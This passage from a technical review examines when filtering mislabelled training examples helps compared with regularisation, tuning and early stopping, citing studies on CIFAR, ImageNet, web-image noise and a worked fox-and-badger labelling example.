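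Methods other than tuning can recover some of the accuracy lost to wrong labels without any outside information. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, trained a linear classifier on the noisy labels, replaced every label with the classifier's prediction and trained again, choosing the best penalty at each stage. Retraining reduced the error most for datasets of moderate size, and with large datasets it was nearly as accurate as training on correct labels.

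This works because the position of a photograph is evidence of its class, which the classifier can use to correct some of the labels. When none of the labels were wrong, retraining lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from correcting labels. Repeating the process too many times made the classifier worse. Takanami and colleagues derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not yet rigorous, and checked them by simulation.

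### Why the gain fades as data grow

A perfect filter at 20% noise is worth 2.2 times the data however large the dataset is, but extra data eventually stop being useful. If the data are worth N clean examples, the averaging classifier's accuracy is approximately

Φ(‖v‖ / √(1 + p/(N‖v‖²)))

where ‖v‖ is the distance from the origin to the centre of each cloud, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. As N grows, the fraction p/(N‖v‖²) vanishes and accuracy approaches Φ(‖v‖), which is the best possible because the clouds overlap. Filtering does not raise this ceiling.

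The table uses p = 100,000, ‖v‖ = 2 and a noise rate of 20%. The ceiling is 97.7%.

| Photographs | Accuracy without filtering | Accuracy after a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| 5,000 | 69.8% | 77.1% |
| 50,000 | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| 500,000 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| 5,000,000 | 97.6% | 97.7% |

The gain peaks at over 7 points in this table and shrinks to less than half a point at 500,000 photographs. It is also smaller at 500 photographs, where the classifier would learn little even from clean labels. How much data is plenty depends on the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions instead of 100,000, the charity would already be close to the ceiling with 5,000 photographs.

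Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, draw the same distinction for data selection in general. Selection accelerates training if it reaches the same final performance with less data, and it advances the model if the final performance is better. They prove that selection cannot advance the model when the training data and the target define the same objective on average, since training on all the data then leads to the best attainable model. Symmetric noise fits this pattern for the averaging classifier because it only rescales the average that the classifier learns from.

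Wang and colleagues tested the idea on language models, but without random label errors. They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical web text. When the target was more text of the same kind, the best selection method averaged 17.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 17.2% for using all the data. When the target was a blend of two other mathematical datasets, the same method reached 31.3%. Because the training budget was finite, the second result suggests a lasting gain but does not prove one.

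### A labeller with a tilted boundary

The gain from filtering does not fade if the errors are systematic. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out the error of ridge regression for such errors. The inputs form a single round cloud, and a flat boundary through its centre separates the two true classes. The labeller uses a boundary tilted away from the true one, and so mislabels the inputs that lie between the two. A tilt of 36 degrees makes 36/180 = 20% of the labels wrong.

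An oracle, a separate classifier whose boundary may be imperfect, then selects which examples to keep. Under the rule that removes wrong labels, it keeps an example only if the given label matches the oracle's label. The learner trains on the remaining examples without access to the oracle's labels. Dohmatob and colleagues derived the exact test error as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in a fixed proportion. The error is the angle between the learned boundary and the true one, divided by 180 degrees.

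With unlimited data and no filter, ridge regression learns the labeller's boundary and has an error of 20%. Removing every wrong label with a perfect oracle permanently halves this error but does not eliminate it, because the removals leave a gap in the data that biases the result. The remaining examples lie symmetrically around a direction halfway between the labeller's and the true one. The averaging classifier learns this halfway direction, which is 18 degrees from the true one, and its error is 10%.

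### Keeping easy or hard examples

The oracle can also select examples by difficulty. An example is easy if it lies far from the oracle's boundary and hard if it lies close to it. Unlike removing wrong labels, selecting by difficulty does not require looking at the labels, but the two can be combined.

Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem about "keep easy" and "keep hard" covers the rule that ignores labels. It compares ways of keeping a fixed share of the examples when data are plentiful and there is almost no regularisation penalty. When the oracle is nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the labeller is also nearly perfect, and keeping the easiest does if the labeller is poor.

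The second result makes sense because a tilted labeller makes most of its mistakes close to the true boundary. With a tilt of 36 degrees, about 45% of labels are wrong at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, 8% at 1 and 0.3% at 2. Keeping easy examples therefore removes many wrong labels without checking any. This would not work if the errors were independent of the input, as in the averaging example. When the labels are correct, hard examples are more useful because they show more precisely where the boundary is.

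The theorem does not show that discarding data is better than keeping everything. In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues compared keeping the hardest examples with choosing at random, for good and poor labellers and for small and large datasets. Using all the data gave the lowest error in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where data were plentiful and the labels perfect, keeping a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error. The simulations that checked the theory in detail used a penalty close to zero, so they do not show how much selection helps once the penalty is tuned.

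### ImageNet and competition mathematics

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested selection on ImageNet, using one network to label the images and judge their difficulty. A new network learned better from the easy examples when the first had trained on 160,000 images, but better from the hard ones when the first had trained on all 1.2 million. In the second case, the results came close to training on the original human labels. Because the same network supplied the labels and chose the examples, this experiment tests selection by difficulty, not the removal of wrong labels by an independent judge.

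In a further test, they trained networks over several rounds, each time on labels from the previous network. Accuracy fell from round to round when they used all the examples but held steady when they kept only hard examples with valid labels. The test selected for difficulty and label validity together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

They apply the same theory to LIMO and s1, two methods that fine-tune language models on small, carefully chosen sets of mathematical problems. The base model solved 16.5% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. It solved 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full pool of 59,000 examples behind s1, and 56.7% after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples selected from that pool. In separate experiments on the hardest AIME questions, more data usually helped. Accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000, 47.9% with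 114,000 and 64.9% with a million.

Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the base model as the labeller. It is good at typical AIME problems, so a few hard examples are enough, but poor at the hardest ones, where it needs much more data. The evidence for this explanation is thin. AIME 2024 had 30 problems, so the advantage of the 1,000 selected examples is one extra problem solved. The datasets in the second comparison also come from different sources. The base model is not really the labeller either, since a larger model wrote the solutions used for training, as Dohmatob and colleagues note. Because LIMO and s1 select for both correctness and difficulty, their results cannot show how much of any gain comes from removing wrong answers.

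### The hardest 2p examples

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, extended the theory by working out the best selection by difficulty, rather than comparing only the easiest examples with the hardest. The main result assumes that the labels and the oracle are perfect and that there are many more examples than dimensions. Under these assumptions, the best strategy is to keep only about 2p of the n examples, all from two thin bands close to the boundary, and train without a penalty. The error is then about 0.230p/n, whereas with all the data it shrinks only in proportion to √(p/n).

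With 40 dimensions and 4,000 examples, for instance, ridge regression on all of them has an error of about 2.4%. Training on the best 80 examples lowers it to about 0.23%. The bands must leave a small gap around the boundary. Simply keeping the hardest examples gives an error of 0.266p/n, so, contrary to the earlier paper, "keep hard" is only close to optimal.

None of this gain comes from cleaning, because there are no wrong labels to remove. Some of it may come from compensating for an unsuitable loss function, since Dohmatob associates the slow rate with losses such as the squared loss. The assumption of a perfect oracle is also very strong. Such an oracle could classify new inputs directly, and the selected examples would show where the boundary is even without their labels, because they all lie along it.

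When there are far fewer examples (n) than dimensions (p), the advice reverses. With correct labels and a perfect oracle, the best strategy is to keep the easiest 54% of the examples. The error is about ½ − 0.286√(n/p), compared with ½ − 0.254√(n/p) for using everything, so discarding the harder 46% helps as much as adding 27% more data. Dohmatob found that using all the examples was best when the oracle's boundary was 36 degrees off.

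## What happens when filtering is tested against a tuned model?

In the simplified model of two round clouds, a filter could improve even the best-tuned classifier. Real data are messier, so we need experiments to measure how much of this gain remains. Few experiments tune the model separately with and without the filter, and the results depend heavily on which labels the researchers used to choose the settings.

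### Filtering against tuning on 52 datasets

In *The Potential Benefits of Filtering Versus Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014) compared the two defences on 52 datasets. They added no label noise, so the filters had to find whatever examples in ordinary data make a classifier worse, which can include correctly labelled ones. The six learning algorithms were a neural network, a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, naive Bayes and RIPPER, which learns lists of rules.

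Smith and colleagues tuned each algorithm on each dataset by trying ten random settings and keeping the one with the highest cross-validation accuracy. Their ensemble filter used nine classifiers with default settings. It removed an example if the share of predictions matching its label fell below a threshold. They tried thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. For an adaptive filter, they also selected the classifiers, starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that raised accuracy most, until no addition helped.

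| Method | Accuracy, averaged over algorithms and datasets |
|---|---|
| Default settings, no filter | 79.15% |
| Tuning | 81.61% |
| Ensemble filter | 82.11% |
| Ensemble filter built from tuned classifiers | 83.42% |
| Adaptive filter | 87.52% |

The adaptive filter seems to gain more than three times as much as tuning, but Smith and colleagues present its accuracy as an optimistic estimate of what filtering could achieve. They chose each filter by its accuracy on the same examples they used to report the result, so a filter could be chosen partly through luck. The more options there are, the more luck is likely to inflate the chosen filter's accuracy.

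Suppose a dataset has 200 examples and every option has a true accuracy of 80%. Measured accuracy would typically be off by 2.8 points. If these errors were independent, the best of ten options would appear to score about 84%, and the best of 135 about 87%. Tuning had ten options, while the adaptive search could try up to 45 combinations of classifiers at each of three thresholds, or 135 in all. Options tested on the same examples tend to have errors in the same direction, so chance probably inflated the best scores by less than this, but it could still have inflated the adaptive filter's score by far the most.

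The ordinary ensemble filter allows a fairer comparison because it has only three thresholds to choose from. It beat tuning by half a point on average. The advantage was statistically significant for the decision tree, the random forest and RIPPER, while naive Bayes did better with tuning.

The filter built from tuned classifiers was significantly better than tuning alone for all six algorithms. This suggests that the two defences can complement each other, although it is unclear from the paper whether the final classifiers were tuned as well. The tuning also tried only ten random settings, and a more thorough search might have closed the half-point gap.

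### A benchmark with three million models

George and colleagues tested filtering much more thoroughly, on ten text datasets and nine tabular ones. Fifteen of the 19 had two classes. In one set of experiments, they redrew 30% of the labels at random, which makes about 15% of all labels wrong when there are two classes. In another, imperfect automatic rules voted on each label. Between 3% and 50% of these labels were wrong, depending on the dataset, and the errors were concentrated where the rules worked badly.

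They used linear models and boosted decision trees, both as detectors of wrong labels and as final classifiers. For each combination, they drew 12 random settings for the detector's model and 12 for the final classifier, then tried removing between 0% and 90% of the examples in steps of ten percentage points. They trained about three million models in total. Because 0% was one of the options, tuning could result in no filtering.

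George and colleagues mainly compared the filters with a tuned model trained on all the data. They also compared the filters with random removal and with a perfect filter. They measured success by log loss (cross-entropy) on clean test labels.

The perfect filter consistently beat the tuned model without filtering on labels from the automatic rules, even though it left fewer training examples. Regularisation therefore had not removed all the harm from wrong labels. Real detectors also beat the unfiltered model most of the time, provided the researchers chose all the settings using clean validation labels. A few detectors did no better than no filtering or random removal, but George and colleagues think more careful tuning could improve them.

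With noisy validation labels, filtering did not improve the results and often made them slightly worse. Tuning usually resulted in no examples being removed, although removing some would have given better results on the test set.

The best L2 penalty was also usually weaker after filtering, even though a smaller training set would normally need a stronger one. The two defences therefore do partly the same job. An experiment that uses the same penalty with and without filtering can be unfair to either side, because the penalty may be too strong for the filtered data or too weak for the unfiltered data.

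Filtering also usually worked less well with noisy labels from the rules than with randomly redrawn ones, and success with one type of noise did not predict success with the other. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore be of little help in predicting how a filter will handle real errors.

Most detectors removed a disproportionate share of examples from the rarer classes. George and colleagues tried to prevent this by filtering each class separately, so that the classes kept their proportions. This made little difference on most datasets, and on the rest it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. How well a detector ranked the wrong labels was only mildly related to how good the final classifier was.

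Detectors were more dependable for choosing which labels people should review. When the researchers corrected the 10% of labels that a detector rated most likely to be wrong, the final model usually improved more than when they corrected a random 10%.

### Why noisy validation labels can mislead

The failure with noisy validation labels may have arisen because George and colleagues chose their settings by log loss rather than accuracy. For two classes under symmetric noise, accuracy on noisy labels equals ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times clean accuracy, so the more accurate model should still score higher on them.

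If a model gives the true class a probability of p, its expected log loss on a noisy label is

−(1 − ρ) ln p − ρ ln(1 − p)

The expected loss on noisy validation labels is lowest when the model's confidence p equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 20%, the ideal confidence is therefore 80%, even for a model that is always right. A model trained on the unfiltered labels learns roughly this level of confidence. A model trained after good filtering becomes more confident, which increases its loss whenever a validation label is wrong.

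Suppose the charity's unfiltered model identifies 90% of animals correctly and is always 80% confident in its answer. After filtering, the model identifies 98% correctly and is always 99% confident.

| Measure | Without filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy on noisy labels | 74% | 79% |
| Log loss on clean labels | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Log loss on noisy labels | 0.58 | 0.98 |

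The filtered model is better by every measure except log loss on noisy labels, where it is much worse. Someone who tuned by that measure would decide not to filter.

The charity could avoid the problem by tuning for accuracy. If it knew the noise rate, it could also convert the filtered model's predictions into probabilities for the noisy labels before computing the loss. A 99% chance of a fox becomes a 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.2 = 79.4% chance of the label "fox". With this correction, the filtered model's log loss on noisy labels falls to 0.52, and the model again beats the unfiltered one.

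Noisy labels also make small differences harder to detect. Suppose filtering raises clean accuracy from 90% to 92%, and the two models disagree on 8% of photographs. With 500 checked labels, the better model scores higher about 94% of the time. With 500 noisy labels, its expected lead shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, and it scores higher only about 83% of the time. But noisy labels are plentiful, and with 5,000 of them the charity would almost always pick the better model.

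### When the errors follow a pattern

Accuracy on noisy labels can still be a useful guide if the error rate depends on the class. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that in this case a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, which is 1 − ρ. The proof requires that a perfect classifier exists and that, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. If another classifier's noisy accuracy falls short of 1 − ρ, its error on clean labels is at most that shortfall divided by the smallest gap, within any class, between the frequencies of the correct label and a wrong one.

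For volunteers who label 40% of foxes as badgers but make no mistakes on badgers, the smallest gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A classifier that falls one percentage point short of the maximum could therefore have a clean error of up to 5%.

Chen and colleagues also bounded the error from using a limited validation set. With 1,000 noisy labels, there is a 99% chance that a given model's measured accuracy overstates its true accuracy on noisy labels by no more than 4.8 percentage points. That bound is tight enough to reject a bad model but can't guarantee the right choice between two similar ones.

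The theorem also does not guarantee that noisy accuracy will rank two imperfect models correctly. With the same volunteers and equal numbers of both animals, it can favour the worse model.

| Model | Foxes identified | Badgers identified | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 100% | 84% | 92% | 72% |

Misidentifying a badger always lowers agreement with the labels by a point, while misidentifying a fox lowers it by only a fifth as much on average, because 40% of foxes are labelled "badger". Model A makes more mistakes overall, but they are all on foxes, so it scores higher on noisy accuracy, and more validation data would not fix this.

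Validation labels produced by automatic rules can be even more misleading. For example, the rule that marks film reviews containing "pleasant" as positive also marks reviews that call a film "not pleasant" as positive. When the same rule labels the validation set, a model that only looks for the word scores perfectly on these reviews. A filter that removed the errors would help the model classify the reviews correctly but would lower its validation score. This is probably another reason why noisy validation failed in the benchmark by George and colleagues, though their results do not separate this effect from that of log loss.

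Choosing when to stop training seems easier than choosing a filter. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that noisy validation accuracy reliably predicted clean accuracy on standard image datasets, including under class-dependent noise. The candidates here are successive stages of one network, which probably differ mainly in how many wrong labels they have memorised. A filter can also change which kinds of mistakes the model makes, as with models A and B.

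A validation set also takes examples away from training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes instead to track how much the network's predictions on the training set change during training, and to stop when these changes reach a local minimum.

### How best to use clean labels

The benchmark led George and colleagues to doubt the value of filtering in practice, because filtering needed clean labels to choose its settings, especially the share of examples to remove. They call it a waste to use clean labels only for this when a model could be trained on them instead, and suggest methods that learn from trusted and untrusted examples together.

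Research on text classification supports this doubt. *Weakly supervised* methods train on labels from automatic rules, but many also use clean validation labels, for example to decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model on those clean labels beat all the sophisticated weakly supervised methods in almost all cases. On most datasets, a little over ten clean examples per class could be enough. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore counts weak labels as useful only if a model that learns from them does significantly better than one trained on the validation labels alone.

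The answer may be different for the charity, whose 50,000 noisy photographs are worth 18,000 clean ones in the averaging model. Adding 500 checked photographs to the training set would raise this to at most 18,500. Using them to choose a good filter could bring it much closer to 40,000, the worth after perfect filtering. Checked labels can therefore be more useful for choosing settings than for training when noisy data are plentiful and the errors are random.

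But if the errors are random, accuracy on noisy labels can guide the choice of settings just as well, so the charity would not need the checked labels for this. Checked labels are most needed for choosing settings when the errors follow a pattern. They are also most useful for training in that case, because more noisy labels would only repeat the same mistakes. The charity could use them for both by choosing the settings first, then adding the checked photographs to the training set and retraining the model.

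### Sample selection with a tuned weight penalty

Lakshya (2021), in *Behaviour of Sample Selection Techniques Under Explicit Regularization*, asked whether methods that select examples during training still help once every network has its own tuned L2 penalty. The study compared a plain network with MentorNet, which uses one network to favour low-loss examples, and with Co-teaching and two of its variants, Co-teaching-plus and JoCoR. Co-teaching-plus keeps its two networks different from each other, while JoCoR makes them more alike.

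Lakshya searched for the best penalty separately for each method, dataset and type of noise. In the pair-flip cases, 45% of the labels were wrong, and all mislabelled examples from a class had the same wrong label. NEWS is a text dataset with seven classes. The last column of the table gives the best result among the four selection methods. For MNIST and NEWS, it covers only three, because Lakshya did not test JoCoR on them.

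| Dataset and noise | Plain network | Co-teaching | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% symmetric | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 95.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, 45% pair flip | 77.1% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 59.2% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 49.2% | 48.6% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair flip | 48.2% | 38.8% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 37.6% | 47.8% | 53.6% |
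| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 22.9% | 38.4% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair flip | 25.1% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| NEWS, 20% symmetric | 36.6% | 38.8% | 42.3% |
| NEWS, 50% symmetric | 26.2% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| NEWS, 45% pair flip | 27.4% | 29.1% | 30.2% |

The plain network came first in only one of the 12 cases, CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise, where it led by more than 8 points. In three others, it beat at least one selection method. But on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, the best selection method led by 16 and 21 points, so tuning the weight penalty was not enough to replace selection.

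Tuning also changed how the selection methods compared. In eight of the 12 cases, the ranking differed from the one Lakshya expected from earlier papers. MentorNet, for example, nearly caught up with Co-teaching. Some of the differences between published methods may therefore come from how well their authors regularised them.

These results probably overstate how much selection improves a well-regularised network. Lakshya trained every network for 200 epochs and averaged its accuracy over the last ten, so the plain network did not benefit from early stopping. The CIFAR-10 network was also very small. With a larger network and three routine regularisers, Kang and colleagues reached 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, compared with 59.2% for Lakshya's plain network. Lakshya also does not state which labels were used to choose the penalty.

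### Cleaning ImageNet

ImageNet offers a test with real labelling errors and much larger networks. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, filtered its training set with BiT-L, a large image model. They used ten-fold cross-validation, so each image's prediction came from a copy of BiT-L that had not trained on that image. They then removed every image whose label differed from the prediction, which left about 90% of the dataset.

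They then trained standard networks for 90, 270 or 900 epochs, with and without the removed pictures. They also tested replacing the usual loss, under which raising the probability of one class lowers the others, with the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which suits pictures that show several objects. The table gives accuracy on new annotations of the validation set, which allow more than one correct answer per picture.

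| Network and training length | All pictures | Cleaned | All pictures, sigmoid loss | Cleaned, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 82.5% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50, 270 epochs | 82.9% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-50, 900 epochs | 81.6% | 83.3% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-152, 90 epochs | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-152, 270 epochs | 83.8% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
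| ResNet-152, 900 epochs | 82.3% | 84.4% | 82.7% | 84.5% |

The apparent benefit of cleaning depends on the training length. At 900 epochs, cleaning added 1.7 points for ResNet-50 and 2.1 points for the deeper ResNet-152. When the models with and without cleaning were each trained for their own best length, the gains dropped to 0.8 and 0.9 points. Even without cleaning, stopping earlier could therefore provide about half of the benefit seen at 900 epochs.

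The sigmoid loss further reduced the gain from cleaning. With this loss and the best training length for each of the cleaned and original datasets, cleaning added 0.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for ResNet-152. For ResNet-50, changing the loss without removing any pictures did slightly better than cleaning with the usual loss.

Cleaning still helped in almost every comparison. However, the filter, BiT-L, had also learned from pictures outside ImageNet, and some of the gain may come from that extra knowledge, which ordinary detectors lack. Beyer and colleagues varied only the loss and the training length in this comparison, so it does not show the effect of stronger augmentation or a different weight penalty.

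Other attempts to clean ImageNet have brought similarly small gains. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) cites a 0.5-point improvement for ResNet-50 after Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to remove up to 10% of the training images.

### Two studies from 2026

The reported benefit of filtering is much larger when the comparison model has memorised its labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for networks that have fitted almost all their wrong labels. For each example, the detector computes which weights the label would change in training and compares this pattern with the average for each class. It then replaces the label with the closest other class and repeats the comparison. It flags the example if the new label fits its class better than the old one did.

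Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples did not help. Cleaning with confident learning improved accuracy about as much as cleaning with the new detector.

Li and colleagues chose the learning rate using noisy held-out labels, but deliberately trained for 40 epochs, well past the point where test accuracy peaked. In the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 39.4% of the labels they checked were wrong. After two epochs, one network disagreed with 39.5% of the given labels, which suggests it was still ignoring most of the errors. After 40 epochs, it disagreed with only 0.6%. Early stopping would therefore probably have provided much of the gain from filtering.

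Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, found no gain from filtering. They used data on 870,514 apps to predict which ones Google would remove for breaking its rules. The labels record only whether an app later disappeared from the store, so an app that its developer withdrew counts as removed, and a spam app that Google has not yet caught counts as stable.

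Their baseline averaged 11 sets of boosted decision trees with randomly varied depths and numbers of trees. They filtered the training data with three detectors, which looked for unusual apps, apps whose neighbours mostly had the other label, and apps that a classifier labelled differently. None of the detectors improved on the baseline. Removing only the apps that all three flagged did not help, nor did removing every app that any of them flagged. The model did worse as they removed more apps.

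The detectors seemed to find doubtful labels. Two security tools independently confirmed that some of the removed apps were malicious. Among the removed apps with the strongest confirmation, apps flagged by all three detectors were only 0.43 times as common as expected. But these apps made up less than 1% of the dataset, so removing them could not have changed the model much.

The test labels had the same faults as the training labels. A filtered model that became better at recognising rule-breaking apps would lose points each time it correctly classified a spam app still in the store or a harmless app that its developer had withdrawn. The experiment therefore shows that filtering did not help predict which apps would disappear, but Dobles Montalvan and colleagues could not test whether it helped predict which apps broke the rules, because they had no verified reasons for the removals.

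## What if errors follow a pattern, or correct examples are rare?

Suppose 100 of the charity's photographs show foxes in heavy rain, all looking much alike, and the volunteers labelled 70 of them "badger". A regularised model fits the majority label and predicts "badger" for all of them. In the linear model that illustrated early stopping, the average label of this group is −0.4, and the distance penalty at λ² = 10 gives the photographs a score of about −0.36. A detector that compares labels with this model's predictions then flags the 30 correctly labelled photographs. Removing them raises the noise rate in the group from 70% to 100%.

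Regularisation and filtering both make things worse here. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier, which memorises every training example, would still identify about 30% of new wet foxes. The regularised model would identify none, and even the nearest-neighbour classifier would fail after filtering.

The learner cannot detect the mistake from the labels alone, because 100 badgers with 30 wrong labels would look the same. The charity needs outside information, such as checked labels, a second group of annotators who make different mistakes, or a model that learned from better labels elsewhere. A few checks are enough if they cover the right photographs. A random check of 500 photographs out of 50,000 would include only one wet fox on average. If the charity first grouped similar photographs and checked five from each group, the five from the group of wet animals would all turn out to be foxes.

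### Where the errors fall

Wrong labels do the most damage when they outnumber correct ones among similar examples. Suppose each input has only one correct class, and 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, a learner that follows the majority can still reach 100% accuracy with enough data. If the same number of errors are confined to 39% of the examples, about 51% of the labels there are wrong, and the learner's accuracy drops to 61%.

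In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues studied this effect in theory and in experiments. They found that under class-dependent noise, accuracy collapses at a noise rate of about s/(s + 1) when each class's errors are spread evenly over s wrong classes. This rate is 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 83% for five.

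No such safe range exists when errors depend on the input. The most harmful errors fall on inputs whose true class is most certain, and change each label to the next most likely class. These errors can create a new boundary in the middle of a class. An error on an ambiguous input matters less, because even the best classifier is often wrong there.

Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on points from ten partly overlapping clouds. The worst-case pattern of label errors lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. At 10%, confident learning and Co-teaching both improved on ordinary training. At higher rates, confident learning had little effect and Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training.

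The worst case is probably unusual, since the researchers expect real errors to fall mainly on ambiguous inputs. They also tested a less extreme pattern on CIFAR-10, in which errors depended on how similar each picture looked to other classes. With 40% of the labels wrong and two possible wrong classes, accuracy was 84.3% with confident learning and 78.3% with mixup. Both had scored about 86% under class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100, mixup did better, scoring 50.3% against 36.4% for confident learning. All methods used their default settings, so tuning might change these rankings.

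### Wrong pictures from the web

Image searches produce another kind of error, in which the mislabelled picture may not belong to any class in the dataset. For example, a search for "ladybug" can return a fly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected 212,588 pictures, mostly by searching for class names. Three to five people checked each picture against its label, making about 800,000 judgements in total.

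The researchers then took two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), and replaced between 0% and 80% of the pictures with wrongly labelled ones from the web, at ten noise levels. They also made versions with symmetric noise for comparison. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten levels for networks trained from scratch. MentorMix, the researchers' own method, combines mixup with MentorNet, which gives more weight to low-loss examples.

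| Method | Mini-ImageNet, symmetric | Mini-ImageNet, web | Cars, symmetric | Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Tuned dropout | 59.3% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Tuned mixup | 60.7% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| MentorNet | 61.8% | 65.1% | 56.8% | 78.9% |
| MentorMix | 70.9% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 83.6% |

Web errors did less harm than symmetric ones, but specialised methods also improved accuracy less on them. On web errors, tuned dropout beat MentorNet on both datasets, by 5 points on Stanford Cars. This is good evidence for tuning a regulariser first, because Jiang and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method at every noise level. However, they reported each method's peak accuracy on a clean validation set, which amounts to ideal early stopping, so someone with only noisy labels might do worse.

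Early stopping mattered less for web errors. Under symmetric noise, accuracy fell sharply after its peak as the networks memorised wrong labels. With web errors the fall was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn patterns first under this kind of noise. But memorising the errors may also have done little harm to test accuracy, since learning to call a fly a ladybug does not lower accuracy on a test set that contains no flies.

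Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet raised the accuracy of ordinary training on web errors from 64.9% to 81.6% on Mini-ImageNet and from 77.7% to 82.4% on Stanford Cars. Across seven pre-trained networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy after further training on web errors, at 0.91 for Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 for Stanford Cars. Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so pre-training had already shown the networks those classes with mostly correct labels, which is the kind of outside information needed in the wet-fox example.

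### Human mistakes in CIFAR

The human labels for CIFAR used in several earlier experiments come from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Three paid workers labelled each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and one worker labelled each picture in CIFAR-100. Individual workers got about 18% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, but a majority vote among the three lowered this to 9%. The "worst" set is a deliberately hard test rather than a typical result of human labelling. It uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which raises its noise rate to 40%.

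Voting cannot fix mistakes that annotators share. All three workers chose the same label for 60.3% of the pictures and the correct label for 59.8%, so they all chose the same wrong label for about 0.5%, or roughly 240 pictures. The official label may be wrong for some of these.

For some whole classes in CIFAR-100, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common human label was wrong. Other pictures have more than one reasonable label. For example, a picture of a man holding a flatfish is officially labelled "flatfish", but annotators often labelled it "man".

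To test whether errors depended on the picture as well as the class, Wei and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures. The pattern of errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), which shows that the errors depend on the picture. To measure how much this matters for training, they also trained networks on artificial labels with the same error rates between classes. With the worst labels, ordinary training scored 9 points lower on the human labels than on the artificial ones. The gap was only 0.3 points for DivideMix, and the early-learning penalty of Liu and colleagues scored 1.6 points higher on the human labels. On CIFAR-100, the gap for ordinary training was only 1.2 points.

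The next table compares methods on the human labels. The early-learning penalty appears here in an extended version that, like DivideMix, uses two networks and mixup.

| Method | Majority vote (9% wrong) | One worker (17% wrong) | Worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 91.6% | 89.8% | 82.8% | 55.8% |
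| Co-teaching-plus | 90.6% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
| Early-learning penalty, extended | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing did about as well as Co-teaching-plus, which selects low-loss examples. DivideMix, which drops suspect labels but keeps their images, was barely ahead of the extended penalty at 9% noise. Its lead grew to 1.5 points on the worst labels and 4.4 points on CIFAR-100. Identifying suspect labels therefore seems to help most when many labels are wrong, even compared with a strong regulariser, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

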